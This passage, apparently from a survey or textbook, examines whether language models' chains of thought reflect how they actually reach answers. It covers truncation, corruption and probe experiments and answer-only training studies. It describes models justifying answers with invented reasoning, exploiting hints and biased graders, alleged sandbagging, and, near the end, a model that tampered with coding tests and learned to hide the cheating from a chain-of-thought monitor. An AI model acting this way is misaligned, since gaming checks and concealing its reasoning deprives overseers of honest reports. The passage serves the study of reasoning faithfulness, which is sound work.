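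Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason during training, and that the demonstrations mainly show them to write a series of ordered steps about the question. Kojima and colleagues' results support this. They got 40.7% from text-davinci-002 just by asking it to think step by step, about the same as with eight invalid demonstrations. Valid demonstrations scored eight or nine points higher, which may be what valid reasoning in the prompt adds, although the two studies did not use exactly the same problems.

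A model picks up a black square or a run of A's from its demonstrations but not their bad logic. This may be because the square appears in the same place every time, while each invalid demonstration contains a different error, so there is no rule to copy. Demonstrations that all made the same mistake would be a harder test, because a model could learn the mistake as a method.

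## Measuring when the model settles on its answer

Experiments with planted cues work only if the researcher knows what the cue is. A more general method is to cut a chain of thought short at several points, make the model answer immediately each time, and plot its confidence in the answer against how much of the chain it has written. Researchers call this plot a confidence trajectory.

In Mira's puzzle, if a model derives the label as it writes, its confidence in that label should start low, rise once it establishes that Mira is strong, and be close to certainty when it concludes that she is brave. If it answers PROVED because the goal lacks the word "not", its confidence should be the same at the start as at the end. But a capable model might apply both rules internally before it writes anything, and its confidence would then also stay flat.

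### Cutting chains short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They took chains that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for eight multiple-choice tests and cut them after each sentence. They then made the model answer at each cut and counted how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. They summarized each test by the area over the curve of these match rates, which is zero if the answer never changes. In another version of the experiment, they added a mistake to the chain instead of cutting it.

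| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Area over the curve, chain cut short | Area over the curve, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

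The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% on ARC Easy. On LogiQA it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. A model that settles on its answer late may therefore still reason badly. Lanham and colleagues also point out that a chain can be faithful even if the model decides early, since the model could then accurately report why it chose that answer.

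### Shortcuts created on purpose

To find out whether shortcuts really produce early confidence, researchers need chains that they know to be shortcuts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, produced some in three small models, using mathematics problems and questions about what a piece of code does. They had three ways of doing this on the mathematics problems:

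- **Stated hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is the correct one. The model gets no extra training.
- **Hidden hint.** The correct answer appears as the question's index number. The original model does not pick up on this pattern, but it can learn to during training.
- **Biased grader.** The questions contain no hint, but during training the grader accepts any answer that is either correct or divisible by 5.

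For the hidden hint and the biased grader, the researchers trained the models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They first trained a comparison model with no loophole available. They then trained the other models until their reward exceeded the comparison model's, which the researchers took as a sign that these models had found the loophole. The model trained with hidden hints did badly when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading.

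One printed chain shows how a stated hint can affect a model's reasoning. The problem is to find how many toy mascots Jina has, and the model's equation reduces to 17/6 = 3/7, which is false and contains no unknown. The model solved it for *x* anyway, got 6.61, rounded this down to 6 and reached a total of 60. It then checked the result by asserting that 17/6 is approximately 3/7, and it never mentioned the professor in the chain.

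### Scoring a trajectory by its entropy

Zhang and colleagues measure confidence without needing to know the correct answer. After each step, they insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, then read the probability *p* that the model gives to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a digit). They calculate the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is low when the model strongly favors one token. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17. A chain gets a high score if its entropy is low from an early stage.

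This score is quick to compute but crude. It covers only the first token of the answer, which may be a single digit of a longer number. It also does not check whether the answer the model favors early is its final answer, so a model that starts out confident in one answer and then gives another could look like one that took a shortcut.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B as AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random shortcut chain above a random faithful one. A score that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The two alternatives are to sample several answers at each step and measure how often they agree, and to measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

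| Setting | Entropy, mathematics | Agreement of samples, mathematics | Probability of correct answer, mathematics | Entropy, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.637 |
| Hidden hint | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.947 | 0.774 |
| Biased grader | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.100 | 0.773 |

A second table in the paper gives 0.928 instead of 0.904 for the entropy score with the biased grader. It lists 0.904 for another model, Qwen3-4B, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. The difference is too small to matter here. On mathematics, the entropy score was less accurate than sampling in two of the three settings, but it took about a tenth of the time.

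The 0.100 in the table points to a bigger problem with the biased-grader setting. There, Zhang and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if the biased grader accepts it and a correct grader rejects it. Every shortcut is therefore a wrong answer, and anyone who knew the right answers could pick out the shortcuts without looking at the chains. In one example, the model correctly works out that a constant term is the sum of 1 and 15, then answers 15, which is divisible by 5. This is a real failure, but only the two hint settings help in judging correct answers.

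GPT-4o did much worse at spotting shortcuts by reading the chains, with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.64 on Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics. If half the chains were shortcuts, flagging every chain would score 0.67. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the printed prompt gives GPT-4o the response without the question or the hint.

The models also rated their own partial chains, and in the stated-hint setting they usually gave shortcut chains a lower chance of success than faithful ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, meaning the models deliberately understated their confidence. But the low ratings may simply have been accurate, because the shortcut chains came from questions that the model got wrong without help.

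### Right with the hint and wrong without it

In the two hint settings, a chain counts as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. Ordinary variation between runs can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model ignores the hint completely and solves a certain question in a share *p* of its attempts. It will be right with the hint and wrong without it with probability

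p(1 − p),

which is 25% when *p* is one half. Half of its correct answers with the hint would then count as shortcuts, although the hint had no effect on any of them. The researchers deliberately chose challenging problems, so the models probably solved many of them only some of the time. Even without random sampling, a small change to the prompt can change an answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe no control for this. A simple one would be to count the reverse cases, where the model is right without the hint and wrong with it. If the hint has no effect, these should be as common as cases where the model is wrong without the hint and right with it. Subtracting the reverse cases from the latter therefore estimates how many answers the hint corrected. Running each question several times with and without the hint would also help identify which chains these were.

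However, random variation probably does not explain the detection results, because it would put ordinary chains into the shortcut group, making the two groups more alike and lowering the AUROC. Easy problems also seem unlikely to explain why the shortcut chains settled early, since the model got those same problems wrong without the hint. A more serious problem is that the definition does not specify whether the faithful chains also came from prompts with hints. If they did not, the score may partly detect the presence of a hint, whether or not the model relied on it.

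The definition also misses cases where the model uses the hint on a problem it could have solved even without the hint. And a chain that meets the definition can be sound. In one example, 93 students each take mathematics, a language or both. Of these, 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language, and the question is how many take only mathematics. With the hidden hint, the model correctly calculated that 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 take both, leaving 39. Without the hint, it did the same calculation and got 39, but then answered 28 on the grounds that 28 was more typical of such problems. It seems to have learned in training to override a good derivation.

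### Early commitment and flawed steps

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether chains that settle on an answer early contain more errors. They took chains from two 32-billion-parameter models on four tests, cut each chain at 11 evenly spaced points, forced the model to answer from each cut, and recorded the share of these answers that matched the final one. They calculated the rank correlation between this share and the position of the cut. The correlation is 1 if the share rises at every cut, and low if it stays much the same throughout. They classed chains with a correlation below a threshold, usually 0.4, as prematurely confident.

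This measures whether confidence rises, regardless of where it starts. A chain whose agreement rose from 95% to 99% would count as gradual, even though the model had nearly settled on its answer before the chain began.

OpenAI's o3-mini then checked the chains for flaws such as unsupported conclusions and contradictions. Premature chains had more flaws than gradual ones on all four tests, but the difference was large only on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. Premature chains averaged 0.47 flaws there and gradual ones 0.17, compared with 2.78 and 2.50 on GPQA. Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning, so comparing correct answers is more useful. The table gives the share of correct answers whose chains had at least one flaw.

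| Cut-off | CommonsenseQA, premature | CommonsenseQA, gradual | GPQA, premature | GPQA, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.0% | 4.8% | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 64.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.8 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 64.7% | 57.1% |

The main text reports 12.5% and 3.7%, the widest gap for CommonsenseQA at any of the nine cut-offs. The samples also seem small. The percentages at all nine cut-offs fit a total of 166 correct chains, nine of them flawed, which would make the comparison 4 of 32 against 5 of 134. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about 7% of the time. The result is suggestive, and the GPQA results show a gap in the same direction, but it is too weak for judging a single answer.

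On MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries, o3-mini, used as the judge, flagged at least one flaw in the chains behind 67.2% of the correct answers. Gai and colleagues do not split this figure by early and late commitment, so it measures only how often the judge flagged chains that reached the right answer. The figure also depends heavily on the judge, since DeepSeek-R1 flagged every chain on MuSR when they used it instead.

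One of the paper's main examples suggests that o3-mini also made mistakes. The question asks which idea James might *not* like. The model says that he would probably favor a "control model" and chooses "manual" instead. The paper says this choice contradicts the reasoning, but the two are consistent, because an idea James would favor is clearly the wrong answer to this question.

### When the problem is easy

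A model can also settle early because it can reach the answer without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition, where they could control the difficulty. At any model size, the answers with and without a chain agreed more often on easier sums. On the same sums, the two answers agreed more often for larger models, as one would expect if larger models could do more of the calculation without writing it down.

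*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model's internal activity and its written chain reveal about its answer, using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers made the model answer at each point in its chain. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which answer the chain had reached so far.

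On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions its written reasoning lagged behind its internal state.

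They suggest that MMLU mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. If so, a flat trajectory on MMLU may mean that the model remembered a fact. In that case, the written steps are largely unnecessary, but the answer does not come from a surface cue. We cannot tell from a trajectory whether the answer came from knowledge, a memorized test question or a cue, because all three can fix the answer before the chain begins.

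Some of the text does seem to reflect real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the model's confidence. Boppana and colleagues had less success matching individual moments in the text to individual changes in confidence.

Difficulty affects when a model settles, but *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that the timing depends mainly on the model family. Up to 87% of the reasoning text in that study comes after the answer has stabilized. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41–52% of the text comes after the model first reaches its final answer. Measuring from the first match may place the decision too early, because an early guess can match the final answer by luck. On a question with four options, random guesses at the first four cuts would include at least one match 68% of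 the time.

Results differ on GSM8K, where answers are free-form numbers. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models could give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the trials they eventually got right. A researcher looking for shortcuts should therefore compare trajectories from the same model on similar problems. The best comparison is the same question with and without the suspected cue, but this again requires knowing what the cue might be.

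### Evidence from inside the network

A probe may predict a model's answer from information the model does not use. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether the model uses this information by changing the network's internal activity. A probe could predict the final answer from that activity before the chain began, and pushing the activity in the direction associated with another answer made the model change its answer. When the new answer was wrong, some chains supported it with false premises, some drew conclusions that did not follow, and many did both. This is good evidence that an answer can come first and shape the argument, but because the researchers imposed the change, it does not show how often this happens naturally.

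Anthropic has asked whether the steps Claude writes are the ones it actually took or a plausible argument for an answer it had already reached. To investigate, its researchers traced which internal features contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's outputs. They found that the model added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table, although its explanation described carrying digits.

Barez and colleagues classify this as a latent shortcut and describe such explanations as "lossy, not false", meaning they omit part of the process. That seems too generous if the network never carried a digit. Either way, readers could not have discovered the omission from the explanation alone.

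The example has limited relevance to chains of thought, because the model explained its method after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. A lookup table for sums is also not a surface cue, because the two numbers determine the answer. The example is best seen as evidence that models can be wrong about their own methods. The same line of research also found a chain that matched the computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the network did use the square root of 64.

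### Corrupting the chain

Researchers can also put an error in the chain and see whether the answer changes. In one problem that Lanham and colleagues used, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. They changed the 24% to 20% partway through the chain and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%, so it was clearly using the written steps. The eight tests ranked in almost the same order whether the researchers added mistakes or shortened the chains.

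An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the error or noticed and corrected it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems all nine had solved. They changed the chains at five points, for example by adding a wrong step, a false fact or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, and had each model continue eight times. In most cases the models still reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations.

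The models did respond to the changes. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result that is 12 less than nine times the number. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. Expressions of doubt became much more common right after a change, and a wrong step lengthened the chains of eight of the nine models by 9–32%. But because the test used only problems that every model could solve, some models may have settled on the answer before the error appeared.

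Rewording the chain without changing its meaning caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that the rewording removed many expressions of doubt and that the models then continued in the same confident style. Lanham and colleagues had found almost no effect from rewording in their older model. In models trained to reason at length, phrases such as "wait" may therefore prompt the model to check its work.

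The design of a corruption test can also make a model seem to ignore its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* warns that a model reading a finished chain tends to favor any answer stated in the text. If a researcher corrupts a middle step but leaves "so the answer is 39" at the end, the model may copy 39 even if it relied on the steps when it first wrote the chain. Lanham and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model rewrite the rest of the chain after the mistake.

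## Training experiments: how models learn to skip the reasoning

If a model's answer does not depend on its written steps, its training must have allowed this. Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that end in a correct answer more likely. If the grading program checks only the answer, the sound proof that Mira is brave gets the same reward as the chain that reaches that answer through the invented rule about kind people. Training then reinforces the invented rule as strongly as the valid steps.

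Over many attempts, though, a sound method may receive more reward than a shortcut because it succeeds more often. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability *p* and a shortcut does so with probability *g*. If training keeps only the correct responses and the model imitates that mixture exactly, each round multiplies the ratio of sound chains to shortcut chains by *p*/*g*. The table assumes an even split at the start and *p* = 0.9.

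| Success rate of the shortcut | Sound chains after one round | Sound chains after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 64% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 48% | 43% |

Rewarding only the final answer therefore favors sound reasoning when answers are hard to guess, and the shortcut when a cue is more reliable than the model's own reasoning. The index numbers that revealed the answer in the hidden-hint training runs were such a cue.

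### The formal argument

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes what happens when several ways of responding earn the same reward. It treats writing as a series of choices in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a policy gives the probability of each token in each state. The value of a token is the total reward the model can expect if it writes that token and then makes the best possible choices. Under an optimal policy, the model writes only tokens with the highest value.

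The proofs assume that the sets of states and actions are compact, that rewards and transitions between states are continuous, and that later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1 for each token. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length are enough to satisfy the first two assumptions. Xu then proves three main results:

- **Values are stable.** If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ).
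- **Choices can be unstable.** If two tokens tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only optimal choice. A policy that had split its choices evenly between them would then move half of its probability.
- **An incomplete reward can produce a worse policy.** Suppose the true goal is a correct answer plus sound reasoning, but training rewards only the answer. The trained policy falls short of the true goal if it ever reaches a state where some token is just as good for the answer and better for the reasoning than the policy's usual choice.

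In Mira's puzzle, the sound proof starts with "Mira is tall" and the bad chain starts with "Mira is kind". If both lead to PROVED, "tall" and "kind" score equally as the next token after "Mira is". Even a tiny bonus for valid steps would break the tie in favor of "tall".

None of this proves that answer-only training produces unsound reasoning, since a policy that always reasons soundly is also optimal under the answer reward. Xu suggests that a model may prefer to guess and then invent a justification because this takes little effort, but the answer reward doesn't penalize effort. The closest it comes is the discount, which gives a quick answer slightly more reward than a slow one. Because of the discount, chains that reach the correct answer earn the same reward only if they are equally long, although Xu treats short and long ones as equally good.

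The theory also describes the best possible policy, which can write any chain and still give the right answer, but a real model may need sound steps to find it. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out how training finds a policy, and proves that the sudden jumps disappear if training also rewards randomness in token choice.

Xu's own experiment provides only weak support. Two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model, trained with slightly different safety rewards, scored quite differently on tests of safety and human values. With only one run per version, ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the difference. The tests also did not measure reasoning.

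### STaR and the hinted option

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used answer-only selection to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on its own chains of thought. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes a chain and an answer for each training question.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked as a hint.
3. The researchers keep every chain that ends in the correct answer and delete the hints.
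4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on these chains and use it for the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, this raised accuracy from 36.6% with demonstrations alone to 72.5%. Training GPT-J to answer directly, without chains, gave 60.0%.

As training went on, the model got worse at using hints, so in some experiments Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data. The model then seemed to learn that the hinted option was always right. One question was where Billy might have been while he drank coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station". That is the dataset's answer, so a filter that checked only answers would keep this chain. The researchers give only this example and do not report how often it happened.

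Other correct answers came with chains that gave no real reason. When asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer was therefore a tree. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied chains to collect more correct answers, but this made it more common for bad reasoning to reach a correct answer. On addition problems, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They say that many poor chains would get through on questions with only two possible answers, and they leave open how to filter them out.

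### A middle step in modular arithmetic

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, followed the process in networks small enough to test throughout training. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. One example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 is −1, and adding 97 gives 96.

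The researchers trained three-layer networks on two million such chains, some of them deliberately corrupted. In one run, they replaced a number in the problem in 1% of the chains and the first number of the middle step (18 in the example) in 10%. The final answer was always correct for the original problem. A network that worked from the middle step could therefore get about 90% of the answers right, while one that recalculated from the problem could get about 99%.

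This training used next-token prediction, in which a network learns to continue example text, so it did not test answer-only rewards directly. But the training examples included correct answers after wrong steps, a flaw that can also arise when examples are selected only by their final answers.

To measure skipping, Wang and colleagues replaced the middle number with a random one and counted how often the network's top answer stayed the same. If 18 becomes 50, a network that follows the steps should answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that skips them should still answer 96. A network that always followed the steps would give the same answer about 1% of the time, because the random number occasionally matches the original, and one that always skipped them would do so 100% of the time.

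The network's behavior changed in stages:

1. Within 1,000 training steps, it learned the format.
2. It then calculated the answer from the middle step, with about 90% accuracy.
3. Next, it began to compare the middle step with the problem. When they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers. Accuracy stayed about the same.
4. Finally, it calculated the answer from the problem, ignored the middle step and reached about 99%.

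A five-layer network was already skipping the middle reasoning step by 10,000 training steps, while the main experiments ran for 62,500. The timing varied between runs with different random data, and some runs ended in a different stage.

When the researchers reversed the two corruption rates, so that the problem was less reliable than the middle step, the network kept following the steps. It also followed them when no chains were corrupted, even though skipping would have been just as accurate. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favors the simpler rule, and using the middle step leaves one operation to do instead of two. Equal accuracy therefore need not lead to skipping, and this network skipped the middle step only when doing so was more accurate.

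### The special values

A further experiment used problems whose answers are easier to predict, such as (5 − 9) × 19 in arithmetic modulo 38. Step by step, 5 − 9 = −4, which is 34 modulo 38, and 34 × 19 = 646 = 17 × 38, so the answer is 0. A quicker way is to notice that 5 − 9 is even, because modulo 38, multiplying an even number by 19 always gives 0 and multiplying an odd number by 19 always gives 19.

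Wang and colleagues treat 0, 2 and 19 as special values of the last number because they think these values are likely to make the answer 0. This is true of 0 and partly true of 19, but not of 2.

| Last number | Possible answers | Success rate of the best fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 0 or 19 | 50% |
| 2, or any other even number except 0 | 19 even numbers | 5% |
| Any other odd number | All 38 numbers | 3% |

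The researchers conclude that the networks skipped the middle step more often on problems with special values. They write in the main text that the rate of unchanged answers was lower on these problems, but this is probably a slip, since their conclusion requires a higher rate.

A higher rate would not establish the conclusion either. If the last number is 0, changing the middle number cannot change the answer, even for a network that follows every step. Such a network would therefore keep its answer on 52% of the special problems but only 8% of all problems. The comparison does not correct for this difference, so it is not good evidence that the special values caused skipping. The modulo-97 experiment avoids this problem because changing the middle number always changes the result.

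### Biased options and hidden vectors

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. In a method called COCONUT, the model feeds its internal vectors back in as input instead of writing out steps. Training starts with written chains and then, in stages, replaces their steps with vectors. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained this way learn shortcuts.

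Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions in which option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions. Accuracy fell only slightly. On a test with the same bias as the training data, always choosing C would have scored about 75%, so the shortcut could have raised the model's score.

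The effect was stronger on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. During training, the researchers added to each question a long passage about its correct answer, without saying that it was the answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the test questions had such a passage and 13% when they did not. When the passage was about a wrong answer, the model scored almost zero. A model trained without the passages scored just over 60% with or without them.

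Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on misleading passages to the hidden vectors, because that reliance jumped when vectors began to replace written steps. But by then the model had also trained more on the cue, which could also explain the jump. The study does not include a comparison model trained on the same biased data with only written steps, which would help separate the two explanations.

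Another of their tests suggests that written chains influence answers more than hidden vectors do. When Llama 3 8B received the written chain for a different MMLU question, it changed 52.8% of its answers and its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Vectors from a different question changed 17.9% of its answers and left accuracy at about 61%. The model was clearly using the text, though it may have copied an answer from the wrong chain without following its reasoning.

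### Rewarding the steps

One remedy is to reward good reasoning directly. Mang and colleagues, who described the miracle steps in mathematics solutions, trained a second version of Qwen3-4B this way. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric designed to catch errors such as assuming a pattern without proof or leaving conditions unchecked. A small model trained on Gemini's marking then scored each solution, and this score replaced the reward for a correct answer.

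They compared the two versions using Verified Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of N attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. The table shows the results for AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Requirement | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer and accepted reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

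The stricter score more than doubled, and the gap between the two scores narrowed by about 10 points. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more room for small mistakes.

Human graders found a smaller change. Their counts work out to a false-positive rate of 33% for the rubric-trained version and 38% for the answer-trained one, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall rate also counts a harmless slip the same as a miracle step, so it may not reflect an improvement in the kind of errors a model makes.

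Verified Pass@N also overstates performance when N is large, because a single mistaken approval counts a problem as solved. In the human comparison, Gemini missed about 3% of the false positives. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning in 50 of its 1,024 attempts at a problem, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, Gemini would approve at least one of those attempts 78% of the time. This overstatement affects both versions, so it does not by itself explain the improvement.

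A more serious concern is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks used to train the scorer and judged the results, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the scorer gave full marks were false positives.

Rewarding the chain can teach a model to hide bad behavior. Xu describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. When researchers penalized chains that revealed cheating to a monitor, the model solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to write innocent-looking chains while cheating, and the monitor then caught almost none of it. A checker that verifies every step is harder to fool than one that looks for suspicious text.

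### The case for answer-only rewards

STaR relies on chains with correct answers being better on average than chains with wrong ones, and some of its results support this. On addition, wrong working almost always led to a wrong answer, so the filter removed most of it. After 16 rounds of training on sums of up to five digits, the model scored 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written working. In a later experiment with longer sums, it solved many nine- and ten-digit problems, although it had never trained on numbers of that length. A shortcut specific to the training problems would be unlikely to work on these longer ones.

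Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank explanations for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanation. But they were judging how well an explanation justified the answer, and may have rewarded persuasive writing. They also preferred the trained model's explanations to ones written by people, which the researchers attribute partly to the poor quality of the human explanations.

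The two small models trained on logic puzzles with answer-only rewards differed in a way that fits the *p*/*g* calculation. The model whose correct answers were mostly well supported was trained on puzzles designed to limit shortcuts, which should have lowered *g*, although the two studies also used different models and checks. In the other study, a reward for formally valid steps greatly improved the reasoning behind correct answers but barely changed label accuracy.

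The two views can also seem to conflict because they concern different quantities. Suppose answer-only training raises label accuracy from 50% to 80%, while the share of correct answers with sound reasoning falls from 60% to 45%. The share of all problems with both a correct answer and sound reasoning would rise from 30% to 36%, even though each correct answer would be weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

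A better test would train copies of one model on the same problems and vary only the reward and how well a cue predicts the answer. Researchers would check the chains before, during and after training, using a checker that isn't part of the reward, and also test each copy on problems without the cue. If answer-only rewards generally favor sound reasoning, the share of correct answers with sound chains should rise even when the cue is strong. If the *p*/*g* calculation is right, that share should rise while the cue is less reliable than the model's reasoning and fall once the cue is more reliable.
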